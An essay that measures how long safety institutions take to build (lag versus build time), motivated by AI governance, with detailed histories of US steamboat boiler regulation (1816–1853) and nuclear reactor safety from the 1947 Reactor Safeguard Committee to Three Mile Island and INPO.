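# How much lead time safety institutions need before a dangerous technology arrives

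## What lead time means and how to measure it

Lead time is the interval between starting work on something and having it ready to use. A government that wants to control a dangerous technology needs a safety regime, which consists of rules, a body that enforces them, and technical methods that both rely on, such as a way of measuring the danger. Building a safety regime usually takes years, and other people are building the technology during that time.

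Suppose a regime takes L years to build and the technology will be able to do serious harm in T years. Each year of waiting shortens T by a year but leaves L unchanged, so work has to start before T falls below L. If L is 10 and T is 15, a government can wait up to five years and still finish on time. If T is 8, the regime will be two years late even if the government starts now.

T may be short for artificial intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A rule can become outdated in that time. Some governments decide which AI models need risk management by how much computing power was used to train them, but developers have since learned to get better results by using more computing power when the model answers. *Preparing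 for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers what would follow if AI took over the work of human researchers, examines which preparations can wait and recommends starting early on institutions for new areas of governance. That seems sensible, but it leaves open how early to start. Nobody knows T for AI, and a later section treats it as a probability. L is easier to estimate because people have built safety regimes before.

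### Lag and build time

Three dates describe how a regime came about. The recognition date is the year credible evidence or expert warning of the hazard first became public. The start date is the year someone with authority or money began to build the regime that later worked. The effectiveness date is the year the regime demonstrably began to reduce the hazard, or became able to detect and stop violations.

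The lag runs from the recognition date to the effectiveness date, including any years when nobody acted. The build time, which runs from the start date to the effectiveness date, is the minimum lead time an institution needs.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Imagine a cleaning solvent that damages the liver.

| Year | What happens | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Factories begin to use the solvent | Arrival of the hazard |
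| 1950 | A hospital doctor publishes evidence of liver damage in workers | Recognition date |
| 1950–1980 | Manufacturers dispute the evidence; a few university chemists work out how much vapour is dangerous; the government does nothing | |
| 1980 | A new minister pays for an inspectorate and orders a bill | Start date |
| 1982 | Parliament passes the law | |
| 1986 | The ministry finishes the detailed exposure limits | |
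| 1988 | Factories have refitted, and inspectors measure much less vapour | Effectiveness date |

The lag is 38 years, but the build time is 8, because nobody was building for the other 30. This institution was fairly quick once it had a budget, but someone who read only that society "took 38 years to control the solvent" might conclude that safety institutions are hopelessly slow.

Economists have long divided delays in a similar way. *Fiscal Monetary Activism*, a paper on whether governments should try to steer the economy, quotes Milton Friedman's division of policy delay into three lags: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. In the solvent example, these lags are 4, 30 and 8 years.

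The lag is a decent guide to what governments will do if they behave as they did before, while a planner who has already decided to act needs the build time. The build time is the more optimistic number, though, and planners can rely on it too much. The minister in 1980 could use thirty years of existing chemistry research. A minister who started in 1950 would have had no safe limit to write into the rules and would have had to fund the research first, so the build would have taken longer than eight years.

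### Why historians mostly record lags

Both ends of a lag can be dated from records, recognition from a published paper and effectiveness usually from statistics. In a 2001 review of ignored warnings, the European Environment Agency dated the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896 and the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. Such dates can be contentious. The agency gives 1974 for the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer but concedes that some people may disagree.

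Asbestos also shows why the effectiveness date can't simply be the year deaths start to fall. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos dust, appears decades after exposure, so even a perfect ban would leave the death toll unchanged for a long time. A fair measure has to accept other evidence, such as lower exposure or inspectors who catch offenders.

Start dates are harder to find because they are recorded in budgets and internal memos. In 2009, regulators told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, that the early work on a rule is "of indeterminate length" and sometimes makes up a major portion of the whole process. Agencies generally start counting officially only when managers approve a concept document, by which time staff may have been working on the rule for a while.

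People disagree about how slow US regulation is in large part because they start counting at different points. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a median of 401 days from the initial notice and concludes that 13 months isn't excessive. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a figure of about 2.5 years from the advocacy group Public Citizen, which counted from when a rule first appeared on the government's regulatory agenda and looked only at economically significant rules. At the Environmental Protection Agency, such rules took almost four years.

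These studies cover different sets of rules, so their different starting points can't explain the whole gap. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) offers a cleaner comparison because it measured the same rules from two starting points. It covered 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, issued between 1981 and 2010. These took an average of 39 months from published proposal to final rule, but 93 months from the first public notice or agenda entry. Counting from the earlier point makes the process look more than twice as long. Even 93 months is probably too low, since it leaves out whatever staff did before that first notice or entry.

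### The stages of a build

A regime needs at least six pieces of work, and the lead time depends on which of them must wait for others. The durations below are for the invented solvent.

| Stage | What it has to wait for | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the hazard | Nothing | 3 |
| Statute | Enough evidence to persuade a legislature | 2 |
| Detailed rules | The statute, which gives the power to make them | 4 |
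| Test methods | The research | 3 |
| Staff and inspectors | A budget; the last part of training also needs the rules | 2 |
| Compliance | The rules and the test methods | 2 |

These stages take 16 years if done one after another. But test methods need no legal powers, so chemists can develop them while politicians argue over the statute, and an agency can recruit and train inspectors while its lawyers draft the rules. The remaining chain of research, statute, rules and compliance takes 11 years. If the research already exists, the chain takes 8 years, as it did for the minister in 1980. Extra money for inspectors would not have shortened the chain, because recruiting and training them did not delay any other stage.

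OSHA's quickest standard took 15 months and its slowest about 19 years. Nine of the 58 standards had deadlines from Congress or a court, and GAO found that these averaged 55 months, about half as long as the rest. Deadlines may well help, but they may not explain the whole difference. For at least three of the nine, a statute also waived some of the usual procedure, and legislators may prefer to set deadlines for rules that look doable. OSHA can also issue emergency standards, but when GAO reported in 2012, OSHA had not issued one since 1983 because it found the required evidence too hard to compile.

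Training staff can take years, even at an established regulator. Inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) train through self-study, classes and work on the job, and then usually face an oral examination board. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) cites a 2021 finding about the inspectors who check that sites can account for their nuclear material. There were worryingly few of them, qualifying could take more than two years, and the agency had no plan to speed up the process if needed. A new agency would first have to create the courses and find the examiners that the NRC already has.

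The deadlines of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) give a rough benchmark for how long it takes to agree on a test method. ISO gives its committees up to two years to produce a standard on the accelerated track and up to three on the default one. Two thirds of the participating members must vote yes, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. If nobody knows yet how to measure the hazard, the research to find out takes additional time.

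Outsiders often forget the compliance stage. A factory can't replace its equipment on the day a rule becomes final, although firms that read the proposed rule can start early.

### The Collingridge dilemma

So far we have treated L as fixed, but in 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, gave a reason to think that it grows. Genus and Stirling quote his argument, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, people can control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could still have changed how cars were designed and used, but they couldn't have predicted the smog.

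This is worse for a planner than an ordinary deadline, because waiting for better knowledge uses up T while L gets longer, as companies, customers and workers come to depend on the technology and resist changes to it.

Read literally, the dilemma implies that nobody can ever control a technology in time, which is false. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that it isn't a dilemma. The environmental lawyer Edward Parson gives a more useful reply in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. He accepts that there is a tension between knowledge and control but thinks it is much stronger in some cases than in others. If a new machine emits a pollutant that chemists have understood for decades, regulators know enough from the beginning. With nuclear power, knowledge of rare accidents is poor but control is strong, because a few competent organisations run a small number of plants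 and hardly anyone objects to strict safety in principle. Scientific research is also fairly easy to control, since public funders can attach conditions or stop paying.

Parson's hard cases include hazards that work through a newly discovered mechanism, where honest scientific doubt gets mixed up with the interests of firms already selling the product. They also include technologies that are hard to define. He includes AI among these because the term covers many different activities, so a rule written for "AI" can easily miss the danger.

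Collingridge's remedy was for societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to undo. He treated long construction times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure as warning signs. He also thought that people who know little about a new technology can still learn from similar past decisions. That is the best justification for studying old safety regimes, because they can show how long it takes to train an inspector even though nobody can yet know how advanced AI will go wrong.

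### Regulatory lag and regulatory delay

Slow institutions don't always let a technology run free. Sometimes they hold it back, and the two situations have different names. Regulatory delay is the time a workable technology spends waiting for permission: a new drug may be ready years before the regulator lets anyone sell it. Regulatory lag is the time a technology spends in use before rules catch up with it. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, the first federal law on air safety, in 1926. That is a regulatory lag of 23 years. (It counts from the invention, whereas the lag defined above counts from the first credible warning.)

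When a technology needs permission, a slow regulator causes financial losses and perhaps deaths that the technology would have prevented, but it also delays the hazard, at least among people who obey the law. When a technology needs no permission, as has been true of most software, a slow regulator leaves the public exposed to the hazard.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, finds four separate problems within the familiar complaint that law lags behind technology: a new activity may need a law of its own, or existing law may be unclear about it, cover too much or too little, or rest on a premise that no longer holds. She objects that the complaint treats law and technology as two things at measurable stages of progress, like runners in a race. A court can often settle what an unclear law means, but safety regimes mostly answer the need for a new law, so they take a lot of work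 to build.

### The five cases

The next five sections each follow one regime. Three are from the United States and cover steamboat boilers, nuclear reactors and recombinant DNA (genes that scientists cut and join in the laboratory). The other two are international: the inspections that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, and the treaty controls on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Biologists wrote the recombinant DNA rules within a few years, before anyone had been hurt. Boiler laws followed a long run of fatal explosions, and the nuclear inspections took decades to reach a form that worked. A national government can legislate by itself, but a treaty needs the consent of states that may not trust each other. The five include both easy and hard cases in Parson's sense. All of them eventually produced a regime, which biases the sample towards success.

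Each case includes four dates: recognition, start, effectiveness and arrival, which is when the technology could first do the harm the regime exists to prevent. Subtracting the dates gives the lag and the build time, and comparing effectiveness with arrival shows whether the regime was early or late. In the solvent case, the regime was 42 years late. The start date will usually be the most debatable, because someone has to judge which of several early efforts later worked. An abandoned bill doesn't count as a start unless the people who later succeeded built on it.

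## Steamboat boilers in the United States, 1816 to 1852

The first federal safety regulation in the United States covered steamboat boilers. Steamboats had carried passengers on the Hudson since 1807 and soon spread to the Mississippi and the Ohio, where they had to push against strong currents. Builders there chose high-pressure engines because these were light, cheap and powerful.

A typical steamboat boiler on the western rivers was an iron cylinder with walls a quarter of an inch thick. Hot gases from the fire passed through tubes inside it, called flues, which had to stay covered with water. If the water fell too low, the flues overheated, the iron weakened and the boiler could burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains why most explosions happened at or near a dock. The pumps that fed water to the boiler ran off the engine's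 drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, but crews kept the fire burning because raising steam again took time.

### The failed bills of 1824 and 1832

The first major steamboat explosion came in 1816 on the *Washington*, according to Mashaw's history of early American government agencies, *Administration and "The Democracy"* (2008). Philadelphia's city council investigated steamboat explosions in 1817, but Voulgaris notes in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* that no rules followed. That year, a committee of the British House of Commons recommended licensing boats, making boilers of wrought iron or copper, testing them under pressure and fitting each with two safety valves, which let steam out when the pressure gets too high. Congress adopted much the same measures 35 years later.

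In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York Harbor and killed 13 people. The House of Representatives considered barring high-pressure boats, and a bill got out of committee, but Congress ran out of time for it. The committee took its recommendations word for word from the British report of 1817 (Bernhardt 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*). A few states passed laws, but these did little on rivers where one voyage could cross ten states.

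The next bill followed the explosion of the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis in 1830, which killed between 40 and 60 people. In 1832, a House committee proposed to license all steamboats, test their boilers every three months at three times the permitted pressure, and make engineers keep the pumps running at stops. The committee doubted that Congress knew enough to regulate how boats were built. It did not push for its own bill, which failed.

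### The Franklin Institute experiments

Meanwhile, the Treasury had agreed in 1830 to fund experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for science and the mechanical arts, with a proposed budget of $1,500. Historians generally consider this the first federal research grant. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, led the work from 1831 to 1836. His team ran twelve research projects and blew up test boilers in a quarry.

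The team disproved some people's belief that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. When they injected water into a boiler full of hot, dry steam, the pressure fell, and adding more water made it fall further. This contradicted another theory, that cold water entering an overheated boiler flashed into steam and sharply raised the pressure. They also showed that a boiler could explode violently without any sudden rise in pressure. These findings were useful for regulation because an inspector can check the strength of the iron and set a limit on pressure, but can't do much about gas forming inside the boiler.

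Along with the results, Bache sent Congress a draft bill of twenty sections. The bill set a minimum thickness for boiler plates, restricted the metals that builders could use and required a test at three times working pressure. Hardly anyone on the rivers read the research, since the Institute published it only in its journal and in a report of which it printed 500 copies.

### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

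Congress acted after another run of disasters. The *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed about 140 people, four days after an explosion on the *Oronoko* had killed more than 100. The Senate had already passed a bill before the *Moselle* exploded. The House now moved quickly, and the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on 7 July. The act left out nearly all of Bache's technical proposals. In August 1852 Congress amended it so heavily that the result was practically a new system.

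| | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Anyone a federal district judge thought competent | Local pairs, one for hulls and one for boilers, under nine supervising inspectors |
| Pay | $5 per inspection, from the boat's owner | A federal salary, $200 to $2,000 a year for local inspectors |
| Boiler test | An opinion, twice a year, that the boiler was fit for use | A yearly pressure test, at 1.5 times working pressure for high-pressure boilers |
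| Pressure limit | None | 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new boiler, and others in proportion to their strength |
| Material | No standard | Stamped wrought-iron plates of a set thickness |
| Water supply | No standard, but crews had to open the safety valve at stops | Enough to cover the flues by four inches, moving or stopped |
| Engineers | Owners had to hire skilled ones | A yearly licence, which inspectors could revoke |
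| New rules | Nobody had power to make them | Supervising inspectors met at least once a year to make them |
| After an explosion | The owner had to disprove negligence; crew could face manslaughter charges | Owners liable for breaking the rules or ignoring known defects |
| Boats covered | All steam vessels | Passenger boats, except ferries, tugs and some canal boats |

The first two rows explain much of the failure of the 1838 Act. An inspector earned nothing unless an owner chose him, and the owner of a boat that travelled long distances could pick among inspectors in many districts. Owners preferred lenient ones. Even an honest inspector had no standard to apply and no required test, and he couldn't find most weaknesses by looking. In 1852 Congress required a test in which inspectors filled the boiler with cold water and pumped in more until the pressure exceeded what the boiler would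 carry in service. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack without exploding.

Punishment didn't make up for poor inspection. Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, told the Senate in December 1848 that prosecutors had brought only 18 cases under the Act in its first ten years. Nine ended in convictions, and six of those convicted later had their penalties reduced or cancelled. Juries disliked convicting engineers of manslaughter for what looked like ordinary carelessness. Few passengers sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. The rule about opening the safety valve at stops may even have caused some explosions.

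The 1852 Act dealt with the worst of these problems. Owners still paid for inspection, but they paid the customs collector, and an inspector who took any other fee lost his job. One district's inspectors could not cancel repairs that another district had ordered. Congress still required only half the test pressure that Bache had recommended, and Mashaw could find no scientific reason for the lower figure. He also considers the Act less sophisticated than the French boiler regulations of 1823, which Americans knew about. He thinks the Act worked better than its predecessor because it created permanent inspectors who could issue licences and write new rules.

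The inspectorate started work quickly. The Senate confirmed seven supervising inspectors within a week of the Act. They first met on 27 October 1852, and by early November they had drawn their districts, approved their forms, written their first rules and arranged for the Navy to make test pumps. The main provisions took effect on the western rivers on 1 January 1853 and elsewhere on 1 March. By then local inspectors in Cincinnati were investigating a collision in fog, and they soon suspended the pilots' licences.

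A modern agency such as OSHA, whose quickest standard took 15 months, could hardly match this speed. The supervising inspectors held no hearings on proposed rules, and nobody expected courts to review the rules. Several inspectors were already steamboat captains or engineers, so they needed little training. That advantage didn't last everywhere. An engineer complained in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that the next administration was already replacing good supervising inspectors with men who knew nothing about steamboats.

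### Explosions and deaths before and after 1852

In the late 1850s the supervising inspectors reported 1,571 deaths on steamboats in the five years before the Act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after. The first number came from newspapers, which exaggerated. Mashaw notes that in the late 1850s they reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If we halve the first number to allow for this, deaths still fell by about 60 percent.

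Langlois and colleagues used better data. They divided the number of explosions on the western rivers, which Denault had corrected against ship directories, by the number of person-miles travelled. One person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile. The table shows the average of their yearly rates and the number of explosions calculated from their traffic estimates.

| Years | Explosions | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles | Deaths per explosion |
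|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1834–38 | 53 | 0.0226 | 0.250 | 12 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 0.0101 | 0.083 | 8 |
| 1844–47 | 43 | 0.0096 | 0.074 | 8 |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 0.0082 | 0.105 | 13 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 0.0024 | 0.019 | 8 |
| 1858–60 | 18 | 0.0022 | 0.042 | 19 |

From the five years before 1853 to the five years after, the explosion rate fell by 71 percent and the death rate by 82 percent. The death rate then more than doubled in 1858–60, although it stayed 60 percent below its level before the Act. Each explosion killed more people on average, but explosions had not become more common. Boats were getting larger and more crowded, which probably explains part of the increase. Chance also matters when there are only about six explosions a year. Voulgaris attributes 175 deaths to three explosions in 1858 and 1859.

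### Burke against Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi

The historian John Burke wrote in 1966 that private enterprise had failed to protect the public from boiler explosions and that federal regulation gradually succeeded. Many people who lived through the period would have agreed. One recalled in a letter to Scientific American that disasters had been "constantly on the increase" before the 1852 Act and that few explosions followed it.

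Langlois and colleagues object that steamboats were getting safer long before 1852. The explosion rate in 1848–52 was more than 80 percent below that of 1825–29. They credit gradual improvements in machinery, including the "doctor" pump, which kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was stopped. The pump came into wide use shortly before 1852. Boats also increasingly had one owner instead of a large group, which may have made crews easier to supervise.

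Both sides are partly right. The number of explosions did grow in the years before the Act, as the letter writer remembered, but traffic grew faster, and a passenger in 1850 was much safer per mile than one in 1830. However, most of the improvement in the explosion rate had come by the early 1840s, and the death rate was higher in 1848–52 than in the preceding nine years. There seems to be no steady trend that would have produced the sharp drop of 1853 by itself.

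Comparing the years before and after a law can still be misleading. After the 1838 Act, the explosion rate fell by 55 percent and the death rate by 67 percent, yet hardly anyone thinks the Act worked. Congress tends to legislate after unusually bad years, so some improvement is likely whatever the law contains.

Langlois and colleagues tried to allow for this with a regression that controlled for the general trend, the age of the fleet and crowding. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect, but explosions after the 1852 Act were roughly 65 percent lower than the other factors would predict. The effect disappeared when they moved the assumed date of the change to 1848 or 1850. They also projected the earlier pattern forward to estimate what would have happened without the Act. Actual explosions were 77 percent below the projection in 1853, but only 42 percent below it in 1860. If the projected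 rate had kept falling at the same pace, it would have reached the actual 1860 level around 1864. The Act may therefore have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway, but the projection is weak evidence because it rests on few data points.

The same economists suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than the rules did. It seems doubtful that crews learned much from the research directly, since few of them saw the 1836 report and confusion about the causes of explosions lasted into the late 1840s. The Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of long extracts in 1849, but the regression shows no break around then. The research probably mattered more through the 1852 Act, whose technical provisions had all appeared in Bache's draft bill. Not all of his ideas worked in practice. He favoured metal plugs that would melt and release steam when a boiler overheated,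 and the Treasury put a device based on them on hundreds of boats. Engineers hated it, and it was gone by the early 1860s.

The data make it likely that the 1852 Act reduced explosions, but they don't show which part of it did so. Langlois and colleagues favour the pressure test as the explanation and Mashaw favours the inspectorate, but the two began at the same time. Bernhardt found that engineers often ignored the pressure limits and that inspectors were content to keep steam below 170 pounds. Comparing passenger boats with those Congress exempted might help, except that some exempt owners asked for inspections. Longer records are also inconclusive. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) reports that deaths fell from one per 55,174 people carried to one per 1.7 million over thirty years, but much besides the law changed in that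 time.

### The four dates

| Date | Year | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1816 | First major explosion |
| Recognition | 1817 | Inquiries in Philadelphia and London |
| Start | 1848 | Congress seriously considers replacing the 1838 system and receives the Commissioner's report |
| Effectiveness | 1853 | Inspectors test boilers and suspend licences, and explosions fall |

The lag is 36 years and the build time is 5 years. The regime came 37 years after the hazard. The cause of the fall in explosions is disputed, but this doesn't affect the effectiveness date, because inspectors could detect and stop violations from 1853.

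The start date is more debatable. Counting from 1830, when the Treasury first paid for the research behind the 1852 Act, gives a build time of 23 years. That includes more than a decade in which Congress left most of the research unused, even after a Senate committee recommended many of the same measures in 1840. The actual work took about ten years: five years of experiments and the five years from 1848. Ten years is a better estimate for a government that has to do its own research first, although Congress could have saved some of that time by copying the French.

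## Nuclear reactor safety in the United States, 1947 to the 1980s

Ten years before the United States had a commercial nuclear power station, a committee of experts was already looking for ways that reactors could fail. Steamboat boilers, by contrast, had been exploding for decades before Congress regulated them properly.

In the core of a power reactor, uranium atoms split and heat water to make steam, which turns a generator. Operators can stop the chain reaction quickly, but the radioactive material left in the core keeps giving off heat. If water stops flowing over the core, the core can melt, and the radioactive material may escape.

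### The Reactor Safeguard Committee

In 1946 Congress gave the federal government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it. In June 1947 the AEC set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee to examine the hazards of its reactors. The committee's members were part-time advisers, led by the physicist Edward Teller. Industries had usually made their products safe by trial and error, but Teller thought that a single error with a reactor could endanger a whole city. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom* quotes his conclusion that "the trials had to be on paper".

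The committee asked designers to describe the worst accident they could imagine and to show that their reactor would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of a worse one, and rejected the analysis if they found one that was plausible. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) reports that one engineer on the committee wanted safeguards to rest on experience instead of theory and resigned after the first meeting. His objection was reasonable, but there was hardly any experience to use. By 1951 the AEC required a written hazard report on each reactor, which also covered earthquakes, drainage, weather and the people living nearby.

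The committee's first defence was distance. It assumed that half of the radioactive products in a reactor would escape in a cloud, and it wanted to keep people far enough away that nobody would receive more than 300 roentgens, already an extremely severe dose. By 1948 it had a rule of thumb:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius in miles of the area that the reactor's owner must control, and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. For a 10-megawatt research reactor, P is 10,000, its square root is 100 and R is one mile. A power station that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, so R is about 17 miles. A circle of that radius covers more than 900 square miles. No utility could buy that much land near a city, and building far from cities meant paying for long transmission lines.

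Engineers enclosed reactors in containment, a strong airtight building that holds in whatever escapes from the reactor. General Electric built a steel one around a government reactor at West Milton, New York, and nearly all later American power reactors had something similar. Containment let utilities build reactors much closer to their customers, but it also made public safety depend on the building.

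### Licensing private reactors

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage the new industry and protect the public from it, while continuing to make weapons. A company first needed a construction permit, which the AEC could grant before the design was complete, and later an operating licence.

The AEC had already tried this two-step method with North Carolina State College, which wanted the first civilian reactor. After the college answered the main safety questions, the AEC agreed to supply fuel, but it delivered the fuel only after a final inspection. The reactor started in September 1953.

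In April 1955 the AEC created a full-time staff to evaluate reactor hazards. Later that year it had an engineer, a physicist and two secretaries, and within another year it had fourteen professionals. The AEC published draft radiation limits in July 1955 and put them into force in February 1957. It could move this fast because it took the limits from a private committee of radiation experts, and American experts had been recommending such limits since 1934. Shippingport, the first commercial nuclear power station, started up in Pennsylvania in December 1957.

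Technical standards for reactors took longer. In 1959 the AEC proposed rules on where companies could build reactors, but it withdrew them when utilities called them premature and didn't adopt a version until 1962. Mechanical engineers began work on a code for reactor pressure vessels in 1955 and finished it around 1963, even though they already had a code for ordinary boilers, dating from 1915.

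The conflict between promotion and safety appeared almost at once. In 1956 a group of utilities asked to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced type, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The safeguards committee told the AEC that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. The commissioners voted three to one to grant a conditional permit anyway and refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan. Congress responded in 1957 by giving the committee a basis in law and requiring it to review every application. It also made the committee's reports public and required a hearing on each reactor.

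### The boom of the 1960s

Utilities ordered 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), these orders helped increase the AEC's regulatory caseload by about 600 percent between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent. Each employee therefore had nearly five times as much work. The average construction permit review lengthened from about one year to more than 18 months, and the utilities complained bitterly.

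By the late 1960s the industry was also designing 1,000-megawatt reactors, though it had operated none larger than about 200 megawatts. A larger core produces more heat after shutdown, and manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melting core could break through containment if the emergency cooling system failed. Emergency cooling had become the main protection, but nobody had tested it properly.

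The first tests of emergency cooling, run in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, went badly. Researchers let the water escape from a model core nine inches long and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of the coolant ran out through the original break without reaching the core. The model was too different from a real reactor to prove that real systems would fail, but the result surprised people who had expected the coolant to reach the core. The AEC, which had been diverting money from this kind of research to breeder reactors, tried to keep the results quiet, even from its overseers in Congress, and hurriedly issued interim rules in June 1971. The hearings on those rules took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

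By then many people no longer trusted the AEC to regulate an industry it was promoting. Congressional staff had considered splitting the agency in the 1950s but advised against it, mainly because too few qualified people were available to staff a separate regulator. Congress split the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975 with responsibility for safety and no duty to promote nuclear power.

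### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control panel did not clearly show the leak. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators cut its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

The containment building held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. This was a success for the early regime, because containment worked in an accident that the regulators had thought almost impossible.

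But the regulators had concentrated on accidents in which coolant loss began with a break in a large pipe, whereas this one began with a minor fault that people made worse. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The American Institute of Physics quoted its finding that the main causes were "people-related problems and not equipment problems". The commission blamed the operators, but also poor training, unclear procedures and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. According to MIT Technology Review's *Sustainable Energy*, one manufacturer's head of training told the commission he was proudest of having banned engineers from teaching operators, because nobody could understand the engineers.

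The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* also found that the NRC was so busy licensing plants that it had not given overall safety enough attention. When several plants had the same problem, the NRC called it "generic" and could then license each plant without solving it. The agency was still working this way four years after it became independent. GAO's *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History* (1980) adds that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not thought most of them important. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lessons.

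The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year. It tightened the training and testing of operators, opened an office to study incidents and stationed at least two inspectors at every site. The AEC had already begun a trial of resident inspectors at two sites in 1974.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Teller's committee had looked for the worst plausible accident. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely each route to an accident is, which makes it better at finding dangerous combinations of small failures. One of its tools is the fault tree, in which an analyst starts with the accident, works backwards through the failures that could cause it and combines their probabilities.

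Here is a small fault tree with invented numbers. A leak damages the core only if emergency cooling also fails. Cooling fails if both pumps break down, or if the operators switch them off by mistake.

| Event | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A valve sticks open and coolant leaks | From plant records | 0.02 per year |
| One pump fails when needed | From plant records | 0.01 |
| Both pumps fail | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
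| Operators switch the pumps off | From studies of human error | 0.001 |
| Emergency cooling fails | 0.0001 + 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| The leak damages the core | 0.02 × 0.0011 | 0.000022 per year |

The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the failures when all of them must happen together and adds them when any one is enough (adding is accurate only for small probabilities). The result is one damaged core in about 45,000 years of operation. Operator error accounts for about 90 percent of this risk. A third pump would therefore reduce the risk by only 9 percent, while training that halved the operators' mistakes would reduce it by 45 percent.

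Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities assumes that the failures are independent, and they may not be. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the electrical cables. The fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. If a fire had a 0.001 chance of knocking out both pumps in the example, the total risk would almost double.

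The AEC commissioned the first large study of this kind in 1972 from Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His *Reactor Safety Study*, published in October 1975, concluded that nuclear power was much less risky than hazards such as fires and dam failures. Critics replied that it had missed some ways an accident could happen and that the data didn't support its summary. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island.

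Regulators then adopted the method slowly. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the safeguards committee called for numerical safety goals in May 1979 and drafted some in 1980, but the NRC adopted a final policy only in 1986. The commissioners did not encourage broad use of risk assessment in regulation until 1995, 20 years after Rasmussen's report.

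Some of this caution was justified. In the 1980s the NRC found that the true risk of a core melt could be ten times higher or lower than estimated. With 100 reactors, an estimate of one melt per 10,000 reactor-years means one melt a century, but if the true risk were ten times higher, it would mean one a decade. Even after 1995 the NRC used risk assessment mainly to supplement its older rules. In 1997 it required an extra safety system in a new Westinghouse design, even though the risk assessment suggested that the plant was safe enough without it.

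### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The industry moved faster than the regulator. The heads of the utilities didn't need to wait for a statute, and within nine months of the accident they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body to improve how they ran their plants. *Our history*, an account of INPO and its international counterpart, dates INPO's formal establishment to December 1979 and presents it as a response to the Kemeny Commission. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* puts INPO's incorporation before the commission's final report. Both may be right if the legal paperwork came before the formal establishment.

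INPO took on much of what the earlier regime had neglected. *Overview of INPO and its programs* describes how INPO's staff study incidents across the industry for early signs of trouble, warn other plants and evaluate how each plant operates. INPO also accredits training programmes.

Plants ran more smoothly afterwards. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) reports an industry figure that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90 percent between 1980 and 1995. If they fell by the same percentage each year, the drop over the first ten years would be nearly 80 percent. An unplanned shutdown usually means that something has gone wrong, though it is not itself an accident.

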